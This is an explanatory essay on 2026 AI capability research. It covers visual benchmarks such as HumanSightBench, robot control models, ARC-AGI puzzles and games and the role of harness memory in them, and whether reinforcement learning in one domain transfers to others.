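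This is the best evidence that strong reasoning can bring some eyesight with it. But looking again helps only if the encoder and the language model can use what the closer view contains. The Qwen model still got more than a fifth of BabyVision wrong at maximum effort.

### What the best models still miss

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), released in November, comes closest to testing tasks that are easy for people in the sense used here. Three ordinary adults, working independently, had to answer each of its 2,876 questions correctly within 60 seconds. They could zoom in on the picture but not edit it. Su and colleagues also removed questions that could be answered without seeing the picture.

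GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, did best of the eight models. It solved 65.6% of the questions overall, with 83.4% on fine discrimination but only 27.5% on counting.

These percentages cover only questions that models had not yet mastered, because Su and colleagues removed the others after the checks with people. A model could answer almost every everyday question about pictures and still do badly on the ones that remain, so the percentages do not measure how well Astra sees in general.

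The scoring, on the other hand, is generous, because the figures are pass@3, which counts a question as correct if any of three attempts is right. A model with an independent 30% chance of success on every attempt at every question would score 66%, about the same as Astra. Real attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so Astra's accuracy on a single attempt is probably higher than 30%, but it should still be lower than 65.6%.

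Some of the counting questions are also hard to call "easy". One asks how many rings have the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. To count them one by one within the time limit, a person would have to count nearly two a second without a mistake, and three people would have to do so independently. Perhaps the rings form a regular pattern that allows a shortcut. The models' answers were poor, ranging from 16 to 171, and Astra gave 56, 78 and 121 on its three attempts.

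In Huti and colleagues' school examinations, by contrast, models found questions that involved counting slightly easier than other questions. The two results are compatible if the examination figures contain only a few things to count. People can take in three or four objects at a glance but have to count larger groups, so "counting" covers two rather different tasks even for them.

Other visual errors resemble the models' errors on the altered riddles, where they gave a familiar answer instead of the correct one. In one picture, a speech bubble contains the made-up word "cirto". Astra and three other models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt. Better eyesight might fix this by making the letters clearer, but so might a weaker tendency to expect familiar words.

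### What improved between two models

Su and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra the same questions, with the pictures at their original size. The odds in the last column are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 50% means odds of 1 and 75% means odds of 3.

| Category and number of questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination (181) | 46.4% | 83.4% | 5.8 |
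| Following lines and contours (118) | 29.7% | 66.9% | 4.8 |
| Space and orientation (172) | 33.1% | 65.1% | 3.8 |
| Counting and abstract concepts (164) | 11.6% | 31.7% | 3.5 |
| Shapes and charts (722) | 57.9% | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| Reading text (1,318) | 28.8% | 58.0% | 3.4 |
| Objects, colours and actions (201) | 38.3% | 66.7% | 3.2 |
| All questions (2,876) | 37.2% | 65.6% | 3.2 |

Counting appears to be improving at the usual rate from a very low starting point. Accuracy on counting rose by 17 percentage points, from 10.7% to 27.5%, while accuracy on fine discrimination rose by 37. But the odds of success on counting rose by a factor of 3.2, the same as for the benchmark as a whole. The Rasch model would predict this if a single ability had increased by about 1.2 and counting were more difficult for models. This calculation is only approximate because it treats all the questions in a category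 as equally difficult.

The result for line tracing is more surprising, because Chen and colleagues thought this was the skill least suited to reasoning in words, and it was the one that RLVR had failed to improve in their experiment. On the 25 questions that ask the solver to trace a line, Sol scored 28% and Astra 84%, so whatever held models back at the start of the year was not permanent.

However, the way Su and colleagues removed mastered questions could exaggerate the difference between the two models. They do not name the models they used to choose which questions to remove, so Sol might have been one of them and Astra might not. Suppose two models each solve 800 of 1,000 questions. Both solve 700, each solves 100 that the other misses, and both miss the last 100. If nine in ten of the questions that the first model solves are removed, 280 remain, of which the first model solves 80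 and the second 170. The two models are equally good but now score 29% and 61%, a gap slightly larger than the one between Sol and Astra.

A second comparison makes it unlikely that selection explains everything. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page includes results for Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts such as the survival curves in medical studies. Sol scored 45% and Astra 71%, so the odds of success again tripled. Reading these charts also takes professional knowledge and several steps of reasoning, so some of the gain may have little to do with vision.

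So the model that reasons better also has broadly better vision, which counts against the view that scaling leaves vision unchanged. This doesn't show that better reasoning caused the improvement, because OpenAI may have changed the encoder, the training images and much else between the two models. The experiments that enlarged pictures or varied the thinking effort are more informative, since each changed only one thing. They suggest that vision improves when a model gets a more detailed view or uses its reasoning to look again, and that reasoning about a single coarse view adds little.

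### From pictures to movements

To fold a shirt, a robot has to see it and have some way to turn what it sees into movement. ERQA, a benchmark of questions about scenes in which a robot might have to act, tests how well a model understands what it sees, but not whether it can control movement. Zhan and colleagues' four models scored between 66% and 69% on ERQA at the original picture size, and enlarging and zooming raised this to between 72% and 76%.

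One common way to control a robot with AI is to use a *vision-language-action model*. Developers start with a multimodal model and train it further on recordings of robots at work. In many of these recordings, a person controls the robot remotely. Each recording pairs camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the shirt", with the robot's next movement. The model learns to predict that movement, much as a language model learns to predict the next token during pretraining. When the robot works by itself, its software gives the model the latest images and the instruction, carries out the predicted movement, then repeats this with new images.

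Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, produced movements in the same form as text. Its developers divided each part of a movement, such as how far to shift the gripper sideways or how much to turn it, into 256 steps, so the model could write a movement as a short string of whole numbers. Some later systems instead attach a second network that produces a short burst of continuous motion.

RT-2 also gives an early indication of what a language model adds to a robot. The model's knowledge from the web let the robot follow instructions that were not in its recordings, such as picking out a rock when asked for something that could serve as a hammer. But the web data did not teach it any new movements. It only applied the reaching and grasping from its recordings to new objects and purposes. This fits the product model well, since better reasoning improved the choice of what to do, while physical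 skill still had to come from robot data.

That result is from 2023, so it doesn't settle how well a robot folds shirts in late 2026. Still, reasoning should help less with movement than with sight, for two general reasons.

One limit is time. When K3 could zoom in and look again, it took an average of 274 seconds per question on Zhan and colleagues' tests of fine visual detail, and the Qwen model took 67. A robot can pause that long to decide which sleeve to fold first, but not when a sleeve is slipping from its grip, because the cloth would fall before the model finished processing the image. The method that did most to make up for poor eyesight therefore works for planning but not for fast control.

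The other is that small errors add up, as they do with mouse clicks, but over far more steps. A robot that makes ten small movements a second for two minutes makes 1,200 movements. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a mistake that the robot can't undo, it will finish the job only 30% of the time. To finish 90% of the time, it would have to cut that chance to about one in 11,000. A robot can undo many mistakes, such as by picking the sleeve up again. But a system trained to copy skilled operators may have been trained on few examples of badly crumpled shirts, so a small error can put it in a situation it has hardly practised.

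Data for learning physical skills is also harder to get than text or pictures, which people had already put online in huge amounts. Few people had recorded their hand movements in a form that a robot could copy. When a person has to steer the robot, recording an hour of data takes about an hour of that person's work. This shortage makes it difficult to infer a limit on scaling from clumsy robots, because developers can still train them for more hours, in more homes and with more kinds of cloth. A robot that still folded shirts badly after all that practice would be much better evidence that something is missing than a robot trained mostly on text.

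## What happened when AI met unfamiliar puzzles and games that people can solve?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or by programming the solution in. A robot that folds shirts well after a million attempts, for example, has the same skill as a teenager who learned from two demonstrations, but it needed far more practice.

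Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests on this idea. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. The foundation designs its tests to measure the "residual gap" between people and current AI. It accepts that what they measure will change, because each new test concentrates on whatever AI systems still do badly. The designers deliberately look for tasks that are, in Narayanan's terms, easy for people and hard for AI, so the fact that they keep finding some doesn't show how common such tasks are. But their tests do provide a good record of how long a gap lasts once companies try to close it.

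### Two generations of grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, is the original set of ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help, and a person needs about 30 seconds to solve one. The winner of a 2020 competition solved roughly 20% by having a program try combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, going from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. Developers scaled up pretraining enormously in those years, but this one kind of scaling did almost nothing for a task that people find easy.

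In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper attributes the jump to reasoning during the test, and adds that models without it still did poorly in March 2026. But a model can do this reasoning without its built-in thinking mode. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) turned that mode off in the open model DeepSeek V3.2 and used a harness that split the job into finding the pattern and writing a program to apply it. With two attempts per puzzle, the model solved 57.5% of the public puzzles, and 67.25% with a more elaborate harness.

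ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but longer chains of rules. People need about five minutes per puzzle. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24.03% (ARC Prize, 2025). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. All the winning systems can run without an internet connection, so they didn't depend on the largest commercial models.

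Some of this progress probably came from practice. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. That is ARC's colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could produce such familiarity by having a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. The model can repeat this millions of times, after which the private test puzzles would be only slightly new to it. Faisal also mentions a model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that got 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A model that small presumably has very little general knowledge, so much of the test must reward skill at grid puzzles in particular.

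The foundation draws the broader conclusion from the two tests that AI systems reason well only where their training has covered the subject and supplied a way to check answers, whereas human reasoning is "*not* bound by domain knowledge". ARC's own puzzles can't establish this difference, because the designers restrict them to what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another. People already have this knowledge when they take the test, so their success shows that they reason well with knowledge they have, which the models also do.

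### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and is not told the goal, so they must work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. In one game, code-named tu93, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing video games.

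Fast hand movements don't help in these games, and a model receives each grid as text instead of a picture. This removes most of the difficulty with vision and movement, so a model can play well even if, like GPT-6 Astra, it miscounts objects in photographs.

The foundation tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. It paid them a fixed fee plus $5 for every game they finished, and kept a game only if at least two of about ten people completed every level on the first attempt. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarized the result as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%."

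The figure for humans means that at least two people finished each game, not that people usually finish them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* records 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The private games are harder. The two-person rule is also lenient. If only one person in five can finish a game, a panel of ten still has a 62% chance of including at least two who can.

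Most of the games are unfamiliar tasks that many untrained people can work out in about eight minutes. They are not human-easy in the strict sense, which requires nearly all adults to succeed, though ARC Prize was still describing the games as "easy (and even fun) for humans" in mid-2026.

### Counting moves

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, in line with Chollet's idea that efficiency is what matters. Let *h* be the median number of actions among the people who finished a level, and *a* the number the AI system takes. Then

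level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

Suppose the median person needs 10 actions to finish a level. A system that needs 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%. One that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 5 scores the maximum of 115%. (The paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives the limit as 115%.) A system scores zero on any level it doesn't finish.

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with level 5 counting five times as much as level 1, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished. In a five-level game the weights add up to 15, so a system that matches people on the first three levels but can't finish the fourth scores 6/15, or 40%.

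In April 2026, the foundation made the scoring slightly more forgiving. It had compared systems with the second-best person on each level, so one lucky run could set the standard, and had capped each level's score at 100%, so one weak level ruled out a perfect score overall. It switched to the median person and raised the cap to 115%, which increased scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

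Squaring makes very low scores hard to interpret. A system that finishes only the first level of every five-level game, taking five times as many actions as people do, scores (1/5)² × 1/15, or 0.27%. A system that matches people on the first level of one game in 25 and fails at everything else gets the same score. So a score of 0.26% showed that models were far behind people, but it could have come from a slow learner or from a system that learned nothing.

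### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four models tested at launch, with 0.5% on the 55 semi-private games that the foundation keeps for testing commercial models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two newer models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

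At launch, ARC Prize suggested that AI could already follow instructions, and that the remaining gap was in exploring unfamiliar situations and learning from them. The March scores did not prove that people have a separate ability to do these things, because the prediction that more capable models would lack it failed within six months.

The foundation's own forecast was wrong too. It had expected AI to remain less efficient than people in its use of actions, so that even a system that finished a game would need to explore much more than a person. But with its best harness and maximum thinking effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize now describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which leading models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people.

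The comparison with the median person is tougher on the model than it sounds, because it leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level. But it also favors the model, because the scoring doesn't count thinking between moves, and a model can think for as long as its settings allow. People's pay depended on finishing games within a session, not on saving moves, so they had good reason to press a key and see what happened. They may have used many more actions than they needed.

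People are still more efficient by other measures. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid people about $12.78 for each game they tried, before bonuses, or about one twenty-seventh as much. Chollet's definition also includes experience before the test, and Astra was trained on far more text than any of the players had read.

Astra played by reasoning through explicit steps. It kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which recorded how far to lengthen or shorten coloured parts of a mechanism. When another harness let it run code, it wrote separate programs for tu93's maze, fighting and patrols. People may well do the same tasks partly by looking and trying things out. For these games at least, explicit reasoning was enough for a machine, provided that it could retain what it had worked out.

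### What the harness remembered

A language model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness must send it the history of the game before every move. The foundation's *Standard* harness sends earlier grids and the model's visible replies but leaves out its hidden reasoning. Once the history passes 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 42 grids reach the limit. By the hundredth move, the history no longer includes the first half of the game, except for any notes the model wrote in its replies and kept copying forward.

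The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the memory features that each company built for its own models. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning from move to move and replaces old history with a summary instead of dropping it. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of thinking effort:

| Thinking effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
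| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Better memory adds 61.5 points with no thinking and 35.9 with maximum thinking. Going from no thinking to maximum thinking adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the Adapter. Scores with the Adapter were already so close to 100% that extra thinking could barely raise them, so the table doesn't show that Astra needed memory but hardly needed reasoning. Harder games might have shown a difference.

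At the "None" setting, the model could still reason by writing intermediate steps in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps until it runs out of space. This may explain why the model scored only 17.5% at low effort, half its score with no hidden thinking. A model that thinks a little in private may write less in its replies, and the Standard harness then discards the private thinking.

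If Astra produced no hidden reasoning at the "none" setting, the Adapter had none to preserve, so the gain probably came mostly from summarising old turns instead of dropping them.

OpenAI had criticised the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before every move. When they preserved the model's reasoning and summarised old history, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. They estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester had scored 48%, so the model was much closer to ordinary players than to the official human score of 100%.

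OpenAI has an interest in test conditions that suit its own models, but Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, found a similar effect with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The study tried to separate the causes by changing one thing at a time in four games. The Standard harness averaged 9%. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them raised this to 63%. Removing a sentence that invited the model to write notes then lowered it to 36%. Restoring the hidden reasoning after that, as the Adapter does, raised it to 72%. Summaries and notes therefore recovered most of the difference without hidden reasoning.

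These shares are very rough because Lencevicius chose games in which the Adapter was known to help and counted only one run for each combination of game and harness. In one game, two runs with the Standard harness scored 58% and 18%.

He also ran a more controlled experiment, in which a model saw a fact early in an artificial task and needed it much later. GPT-6 Luna always answered correctly when it had the full history. It also did so when the harness dropped the oldest turns, as long as it could look the fact up again. When it couldn't, it was right 7.5% of the time, about the same as guessing among the ten options. The contrast explains why the harness matters so much in these games. What a player works out on move 20 doesn't appear on the screen at move 80, so a model that loses it has to work it out again.

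The human players remembered their earlier thoughts. A person who forgot every thought after each move would probably play badly too, and nobody would conclude that this person couldn't reason. ARC Prize answers that the Standard harness supplies all the necessary information and that a general intelligence should be able to decide what to write down. It is reasonable to test that, and some models do it better than others. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led in the Standard harness in December with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% there and 100% with the Adapter, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. But the Standard score measures note-taking along with reasoning, and people hardly need notes for an eight-minute game.

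The new model contributed more than memory did to the improvement from Sol to Astra. In the Standard harness, changing the model raised the score by 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, and changing the harness then added another 37. If memory is added first, it raises Sol's score on the public games by 25 points, which leaves about 60 for the new model. This second calculation assumes that Astra does at least as well on the public games as on the harder semi-private ones, and that OpenAI's settings in July were equivalent to the Adapter.

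### Help from the designers

Other researchers got much higher scores from the older models by using more elaborate harnesses. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol, with no further training, scored 95.35% on the public games. However, when the model scored below 80% on a game, they ran that game again with more thinking effort and kept the better result. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for the same model in a different harness.

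A model that scored 13.3% on the public games under the official rules could finish most of them with the right software, called a harness, around it. Poor test conditions may have hidden the model's competence, but the harness's designers may have supplied some of it. Anyone can study the public games, so a designer can build in strategies that suit them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

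Models run into the same problem when they design their own harnesses. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models revised the software through which they played, but their gains on practice games often failed to carry over to new ones. Of the 18 harnesses they produced that were cheaper to run than the originals, only five improved scores on the new games by more than five points. The Provider Adapter is much less open to this objection because it only manages memory and contains no advice on how to play.

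### How much was practice?

The part of the improvement that came with the new model could reflect better general reasoning or practice at similar games. The difference matters under Chollet's definition, because practice produces skill without making a system better at learning new skills. ARC Prize gives no details of what OpenAI trained Astra on.

The foundation tried to prevent memorisation by publishing only 25 of the 135 games and designing the private ones to be different from them. But a developer could use software to generate thousands of other small games with hidden rules. These games would suit RLVR well because a program can check whether the player has won. A model trained this way might learn to test every control, write down what each one does, and drop guesses that fail.

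Whether that should count against the model depends on how closely the practice games resemble the test. Many of the people who take the test have presumably spent years playing video games, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them. A model that had learned from a wide variety of games would be in a similar position. But if a model had played a million close imitations of ARC-AGI-3, we could learn little from its score about how it copes with something new.

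Some evidence suggests that the newer models play unfamiliar games well in general. OpenAI points out that Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. Models from three companies also now score above 80% in at least one harness. But all three companies could have trained on games with hidden rules once the benchmark became famous, so these scores don't prove a general ability.

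More is known about how a much smaller system was built, because its developer describes it in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026). The system used an open model, compressed so that it could run on a single graphics card for nine hours without internet access. The system scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard, and a related system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2. In the games, the agent tests its guesses with short bursts of moves. It keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and the programs it might use again. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games, although one of the submissions he selected for each competition used a version with extra reinforcement learning.

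He credits the result to many complementary choices in design and training rather than any single component. His explanation applies to his own system, not Astra, and it is hard to know how much each choice contributed. Lencevicius mentions another competitor who added layers to a similar harness one at a time and found that almost none of them improved the score. Still, careful record-keeping, hypothesis testing and a good open model were enough for Frieder to close most of the March gap, which makes it less likely that the gap came from one unidentified missing faculty.

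### What the games leave out

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that the model is generally intelligent, and it had said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove that. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. They also have fixed goals, and it is clear when a level is over. Someone starting a new job has neither advantage. The same action can have different effects on different days, and it may take months to find out whether a decision was a good one.

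The games also test learning only within a single game. People can usually remember how a game works the next day. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tests whether AI agents retain skills in this way by giving them ARC-AGI-1 tasks they have met before and measuring how much they spend on solving them again. Most combinations of model and harness saved nothing measurable. One agent did store a rule in words for every task, but its harness showed it only six stored entries at a time, chosen before the task was known, so the agent saw the right rule on only 40 of 154 repeat attempts. Another harness loaded its stored skills every time, but they contained only general advice, which made no difference. Here again, much of the failure comes from the software around the model, which developers may be able to fix fairly quickly.

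The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will concentrate on what the organisers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas. Most adults can see the rule in a coloured grid within a minute, but few can come up with a genuinely new idea on demand, so the programme would be moving away from its original focus on tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI.

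## Does training on one kind of reasoning improve the others?

Too much changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra for outsiders to tell whether better reasoning caused the other improvements. Researchers can run a more controlled experiment on small open models. They train a model by RLVR on problems from one domain, such as mathematics, and test it before and after in domains left out of the training. The model's size and pretraining stay the same, so any change in the other domains must come from the new training. Improvement in those domains is called transfer.

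In the single-ability toy model, training that raises θ should raise the odds of success by the same factor in every domain, even where the AI still usually fails. If each domain instead needs its own skill, only the trained domain should improve.

### From games to algebra

In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 100 programs that generate reasoning problems and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on one category of problem at a time. Training on games raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%, a gain of 21.8 percentage points, which the paper writes as 21.8%. The score on "cognition" tasks, which include spotting patterns, rose by 13.1 points and more than doubled.

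| Tested on | Before | After training on games | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% | 2.7 |
| Cognition | 11.6% | 24.7% | 2.5 |
| Geometry | 0.8% | 6.8% | 8.8 |
| Graphs | 19.8% | 22.5% | 1.2 |
| ARC-style grids | 6.5% | 4.3% | 0.6 |

The factors for algebra and cognition are about equal, as we would expect if all the tasks relied on a single ability, but the other factors are very different from these two. Performance on the grid puzzles got slightly worse. The factors are only approximate because each category mixes easy and hard tasks.

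There is also reason to doubt that the model applied something it learned from games to algebra. In a separate experiment, Stojanovski and colleagues trained the model on some games and tested it on a game it had never seen. Its score rose from 0% to 3.3%, a much smaller gain than the one in algebra. The unseen game may just have been very hard, but the algebra score may also have risen because the model learned to format its answers. A checking program looks for the answer in a particular place and form, so a model that solves the equation but writes the answer elsewhere gets no credit. Any RLVR run teaches a model to present its answers properly, which can raise its algebra score without improving its algebra.

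### Reasoning or formatting?

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, provide the data to check this. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a base version that had only been through pretraining and an instruct version that its developers had also taught to follow instructions. After training on competition-style mathematics, the base version's average on logic puzzles rose from 9.1% to 24.1%, while its average on coding fell from 67.5% to 60.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that mathematics training helps with puzzles and harms coding. The separate tests are less tidy:

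| Test | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves (puzzle) | 17.9% → 26.7% | 10.1% → 25.0% |
| Zebra puzzles | 0.3% → 21.5% | 31.5% → 29.7% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 70.1% → 82.0% | 82.9% → 78.0% |
| MBPP (coding) | 64.8% → 39.2% | 62.8% → 53.6% |

Most of the base version's gain on puzzles came from zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. The instruct version could already solve nearly a third of these, and mathematics training made it slightly worse. Training the base version on code instead raised its score to 31.2%, almost exactly the instruct version's starting score. So the base version could probably solve some zebra puzzles before training, and either kind of training got it to answer in a usable form.

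Knights and knaves puzzles, in which the solver decides who is lying, are better evidence of transfer because both versions of the model improved. The instruct version did get worse at coding, but the base version gained 12 points on one coding test and lost 26 on the other. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained with one prompt template can do much worse when tested with another.

The most convincing cases are therefore those where the model already formatted its answers correctly before training. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports one. Training Qwen3-4B to find mathematical counterexamples raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 83% to 88%. A model that only learned to imitate worked examples scored 82%, so the gain came from the reinforcement learning. But finding counterexamples and solving word problems are similar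 tasks, since both are mathematics.

### Which domains help, and which gain

In a broader comparison, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries in SQL, then tested each trained model in the other three domains. For each of the 12 pairings, they calculated a minimum accuracy that they could be 95% confident the model would reach on new problems of that kind. In nine pairings, this minimum was higher than the original model's score. By their formula, the minimum is about 2.4 percentage points below the accuracy they measured, so nine may undercount the improvements.

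Training on mathematics helped the other domains most. It improved all three, and raised general knowledge by as much as 25.9 points. Training on SQL had the worst effect, leaving the guarantee for mathematics 4.0 points below the original score. Formatting may have contributed to these results too, because only mathematics and general knowledge required the model to put its final answer in the same kind of box.

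Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a sharper division between kinds of reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six domains at a time. The models got better at mathematics, code and science whichever domain they trained on. They improved very little at logic puzzles, reading tables and simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) unless they trained on those tasks. The pattern was much the same at both sizes. Scores also rose less on harder tests than on easy ones, even within mathematics and code.

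*When Domains Interact* (2026) likewise reports that training on other domains barely helped with puzzles, and adds that the order of training matters. A model trained on science and then on mathematics scored 12.9 points lower on science than one trained only on science.

Training more heavily on mathematics can also lower scores on other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on the harder mathematics problems, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME, a high school mathematics competition, than after training on the full range, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a coding test. They also tested a 32-billion-parameter model that another group had trained mainly on mathematics. It solved 90% of the MATH500 problems but scored 0.5% on zebra puzzles, compared with 45% for their own model, which had trained on all six domains. The puzzle scoring gives partial credit, so even random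 guesses in the right format should earn more than 0.5%, and much of the failure must have come from how the model formatted its answers.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same six broad domains with smaller models and found that mathematics was among the worst for improving reasoning in the others. Training Qwen3-1.7B on tables raised its simulation score by 14.6 points, but training it on mathematics raised the score by only 5.0.

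They also looked for the reason inside the training process. Each training step moves the model's parameters in some direction, called the gradient, that reduces its errors on the current problems. Let g(A) and g(B) be the gradients for domains A and B, and η the size of the step. A small step on A then changes the error on B by approximately

change in error on B ≈ −η × g(A) · g(B).

If the two directions align, their product is positive and training on A helps with B. Training on A has no effect on B if the directions are at right angles, and does harm if they oppose each other. Yang and colleagues measured this alignment on a scale from −1 to 1 and found values between about −0.15 and 0.15 for every pair of domains. The direction for tables aligned weakly with those for simulation, science and logic. The directions for mathematics and code were slightly opposed to nearly all the others,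 and most opposed to each other.

A single ability shared by all six domains should have produced much stronger agreement. Even so, weak agreement adds up over many steps. Yang and colleagues combined this agreement with a measure of how fast the model was learning in each domain to decide which domain to train on next. This raised the average score across the domains to 33.9%, from 31.8% when domains were chosen at random, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained the same 2.1 points. The Llama model also scored five points higher on a standard mathematics test, even though the method spent less time on mathematics than random choice did.

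The disagreement about mathematics probably has several causes. The two studies used different base models and mostly different target domains, and the one that favoured mathematics trained on far more problems. Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's pretraining included so much mathematics that more of it only sharpened a skill the model already had. Whatever the cause, how well mathematics transfers depends partly on the model being trained.

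### Choosing a method and carrying it out

Scores alone don't show what carries over from one kind of reasoning to another. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, designed a task that makes the model's method visible. The model gets an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and must find inputs that produce that output. One function replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, pairing the last digit with the first. For the output 22, the inputs 20, 31 and 42 all work.

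A solver can derive the answer by turning the function into equations, choosing a digit or two freely and calculating the rest. It can also guess whole strings and check each one, which is legitimate but becomes hopeless as the strings get longer.

Pang and Wang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the first, MONO, only on functions like the one above, where several inputs lead to the same output, and it had to give two answers each time. Half of the training for the second, MIXED, used reversible functions, such as reversing the string and adding 1 to every digit. Each output of a reversible function comes from exactly one input, so the model had to give only one answer.

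Both copies solved about 91–92% of the problems when the functions were new but otherwise similar to MONO's training. MONO derived its answers 85% of the time. The researchers then asked for more answers, made the strings longer, or used functions that change the length of the string. On this last and hardest test, averaged over three training runs, the two copies differed greatly:

| | MONO | MIXED |
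|---|---|---|
| Derived the answer | 48% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 5% | 22% |

MONO reliably used the better method on familiar problems but often went back to guessing on harder ones, where the method mattered most. In most of its failures, it kept guessing in a loop until it reached the token limit.

Practice with reversible functions would prevent this because each output has only one correct input, which guessing rarely finds. Suppose the input has five digits, so there are 100,000 candidates, and the model has room for 400 guesses. If 1,000 candidates are correct, random guessing will find at least two of them about 91% of the time. If only one is correct, guessing will find it 0.4% of the time. RLVR rewards any method that ends in a correct answer, so it rewards guessing nearly as much as deriving when many candidates are correct, but only deriving when one is. Pang and Wang explain this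 in terms of information. Working out one digit eliminates nine-tenths of the candidates, but a wrong guess eliminates only one.

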